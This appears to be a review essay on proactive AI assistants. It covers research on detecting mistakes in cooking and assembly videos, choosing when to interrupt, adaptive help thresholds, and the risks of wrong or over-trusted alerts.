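An assistant that helps someone cook or assemble furniture would probably have to watch through a camera. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), an August survey, describes current models as brittle at detecting mistakes as they happen. Results from the following months show real progress, but also how easily a benchmark can make a system look better than it is.

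*Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm 25 seconds into every cooking step, without using the video. The rule got an F1 score of 0.373 on a benchmark where no published system had scored above 0.27. The benchmark accepts any alarm within 15 seconds of a mistake, so it is hard to outscore a well-timed guess. The rule would be useless in an assistant because it would interrupt almost everyone at almost every step.

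To make a model rely on the video rather than on how long a step had lasted, Chen trained it on pairs of moments from the same recording, equally far into two different steps, where only one called for a message. This cut false alarms from 18% to 7% of checks made during correct steps. But the system checks every five seconds, so 27% of correct steps still contained a false alarm. On a second set of recordings, which it hadn't trained on, 43% of its alarms were right and it caught 18% of mistakes. In 25 detections that Chen examined, the model named the actual mistake in 9, part of it in 3 and a different one in 13. Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model without this training, raised false alarms in 53% of correct steps.

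*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many mistakes its system could catch without exceeding the number of false alarms a person might tolerate. It compared the system with rules that used only the time or the step number. The table shows results for recordings of cooking and of a mixture of other tasks.

| False alarms allowed per minute of correct work | Cooking mistakes caught | Best rule without video | Mistakes caught in mixed tasks | Best rule without video |
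|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 84% | 83% | 21% | 14% |

The system caught most cooking mistakes only when it was allowed a false alarm every minute or two, and at one false alarm a minute the video added almost nothing. Results for the two sets differ partly because mistakes made up 32% of the cooking steps but only 5% of the steps in the mixed tasks, the same rate as in the example with 1,000 people. The rate in everyday work is probably closer to 5%.

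These alarms also came after the mistake, which makes them reactive feedback in the terms used for the kitchen. At the middle setting, the typical delay was 9.3 seconds from the end of a cooking mistake and half a second in the mixed tasks, though more than 80% of correct alarms came before the next step began. TanCRAFT, the tangram system, forecast mistakes about a second ahead with a precision of 45%, but it only had to track seven pieces on a table.

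The most encouraging results come from a narrower problem. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, gave a model the written recipe along with the video and trained it on videos of people making mistakes in the same five recipes. Its F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect actions, was 84.1%, compared with 8.9% for the same model without training. The untrained model classified 88.7% of actions correctly, but 89% of the actions contained no mistake, so a model that never reported one would have done slightly better.

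The trained model was best at spotting modifications that may not affect the result, such as using sugar when the recipe specifies honey. It caught 85% of these, and 88% of the modifications it reported were real. It did worst on slips, which a person most needs to hear about because they defeat the purpose of a step unless corrected. Both figures for slips were below 60%, though the test contained only 19 of them. It too judged actions only after they had ended, and nobody received its warnings live.

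### Judging when people want to hear something

Timing is difficult even when an assistant can read everything that happens. Wang and colleagues tested 15 language models on 384 useful messages that participants had written in group chats. In one test, a model read the chat turn by turn and decided after each turn whether to post the message. In another, it read the whole chat before choosing where the message should go. People who hadn't been in the chats also took the turn-by-turn test.

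| | Models, live | People, live | Models, whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a participant's ideal turn | 19.0% | 23.7% | 57.8% |
| Fell within a participant's acceptable window | 50.5% | 53.7% | 92.7% |
| Came before every participant's window | 46.4% | 39.7% | Almost none |

The models placed the messages well when they could see how the chat had gone, so their main difficulty was predicting how it would go. People found this hard too. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose an ideal turn 32.8% of the time when it had to decide as the chat unfolded, which was better than the human average.

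The models' written reasoning suggests why they posted early. In 93% of their justifications for posting, the models argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn, and in 0.14% they considered waiting. A decision to post was final, so a model that considered only relevance would post at the first turn that seemed relevant. The expected-cost approach depends on comparing posting now with waiting, which the models rarely did unprompted. Letting them see five turns ahead raised the share of ideal turns only to 22.4%.

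An assistant can also look for signs that someone is struggling. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people general-knowledge questions while measuring their mouse movements and the sweat on their fingers. When these signals crossed a threshold, a system offered an explanation from a language model.

The threshold moved after every question. If the person got no offer of help and answered wrongly, it dropped sharply, so that help would come sooner next time. If they declined help and answered correctly, it rose by the same amount. Each person also used a version that always adjusted the threshold in the wrong direction and another that adjusted it at random.

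| | Well-timed help | Mistimed help | Random help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| System agreed with the person about whether they needed help | 61% | 43% | 48% |
| Times the person needed help and got no offer | 21% | 44% | 43% |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 39% | 44% |

People answered only 41% of questions correctly in an opening round without help, and well-timed help did best on every measure. But people also accepted more explanations in the well-timed version, about 10 in 20 questions compared with 6 or 7 in the other versions, so some of the gain may come from the amount of help and not its timing. The system also received feedback on whether each answer was right before adjusting its threshold, which an assistant in a kitchen wouldn't get until it was too late. Even at its best, the system misjudged whether people needed help on about four questions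 in ten.

Like long pauses, these signals can't reveal a false belief that someone holds with confidence. To address such gaps, *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on successful conversations to suggest considerations that a person hasn't mentioned. A second stage picks a limited number of them, and a third works them into the answer. When asked what coronavirus might do to someone with type 1 diabetes, PROPER covered vaccination and other conditions that raise the risk, as well as the effect on blood sugar.

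GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 5. With PROPER, a small Qwen model's score rose from 2.93 to 4.03 on medical questions and from 3.12 to 4.29 on shopping questions. The gain was smaller on programming problems, which usually state everything that matters; there the score rose from 2.24 to 2.84.

This is evidence that a model can find things worth mentioning, but the people asking may already have known them. PROPER infers what people with similar questions tend to overlook, and nobody checked what these particular people believed. A language model may also prefer fuller answers more than a patient would. The researchers acknowledge that wrongly inferring a gap in someone's knowledge could do harm in medicine, and they didn't test the system with real patients.

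### What each approach needs to know

An assistant that fully corrects a person before they start doesn't need most of these predictions of failure. It still needs an accurate model of the task, and the better it knows what the person believes, the more it can leave out. If it is unsure what they believe, it can mention a hazard anyway, as long as the list of hazards stays short.

An assistant that waits until the point of failure needs much less information about the person. TRAFA recognised that someone was about to place the wrong block, even though it had no information about why. But an assistant that waits has to predict the error and respond within about a second, and the video systems don't yet do this reliably outside simple tasks.

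Choosing when to speak by expected cost demands the most of an assistant. It needs to be right about the task, the person's beliefs and their likely plan, and it needs calibrated probabilities and sensible estimates of how bad each outcome would be. If it has a 90% chance of being right about each of the first three, and its errors are independent, it is right about all three only 73% of the time.

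### When the assistant is wrong

All three approaches assume that the assistant knows the task better than the person does. Suppose someone has mopped up the oil but the sensor hasn't registered the change. A late warning stops the person for a moment, until they look down and see a clean floor. An early message may send them to the other oven, so they never see that the floor is clean. That does no harm in the kitchen, but a canoeist who is wrongly told that a channel has a closed gate might give up her trip.

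Longer corrections are also more likely to contain an error. If each fact is 98% likely to be true and errors are independent, a message with three facts has a 94% chance of containing no errors, and one with thirty facts has a 55% chance.

An early message is easier to correct in one respect, because the person has time to question it. The canoeist can ask someone on the bank about the gate or look for a more recent report. But she can't see the gate yet, whereas a late warning reaches her when she may be able to check it herself. Like the assistant, she has more time early on but better evidence later.

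People may not check an alert even when they have time. The students in the gauge experiment had at least 18 seconds to respond after each alert, yet they accepted 35% of the false alarms. The researchers had asked them to be quick, but people also follow wrong advice when looking for cancers in medical images. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people made more false alarms when a computer gave wrong cues than when it gave none, and they relied too heavily on cues that appeared automatically. Presenting the cues in a "confirm" mode reduced missed cancers without adding false alarms.

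A reassuring message can be just as misleading. In *The message matters*, people missed more cancers when the computer displayed "No Recall", meaning the patient didn't need further tests, than when it displayed "Recall". A complete correction can have the same effect, so the assistant should mention any part of the river it has no information about.

An early message has room for details such as when and where a hazard was seen. If the assistant says "There was oil by the right-hand oven at nine this morning," the person can judge whether the information might be out of date, which they can't do if the assistant just shouts "Stop!"
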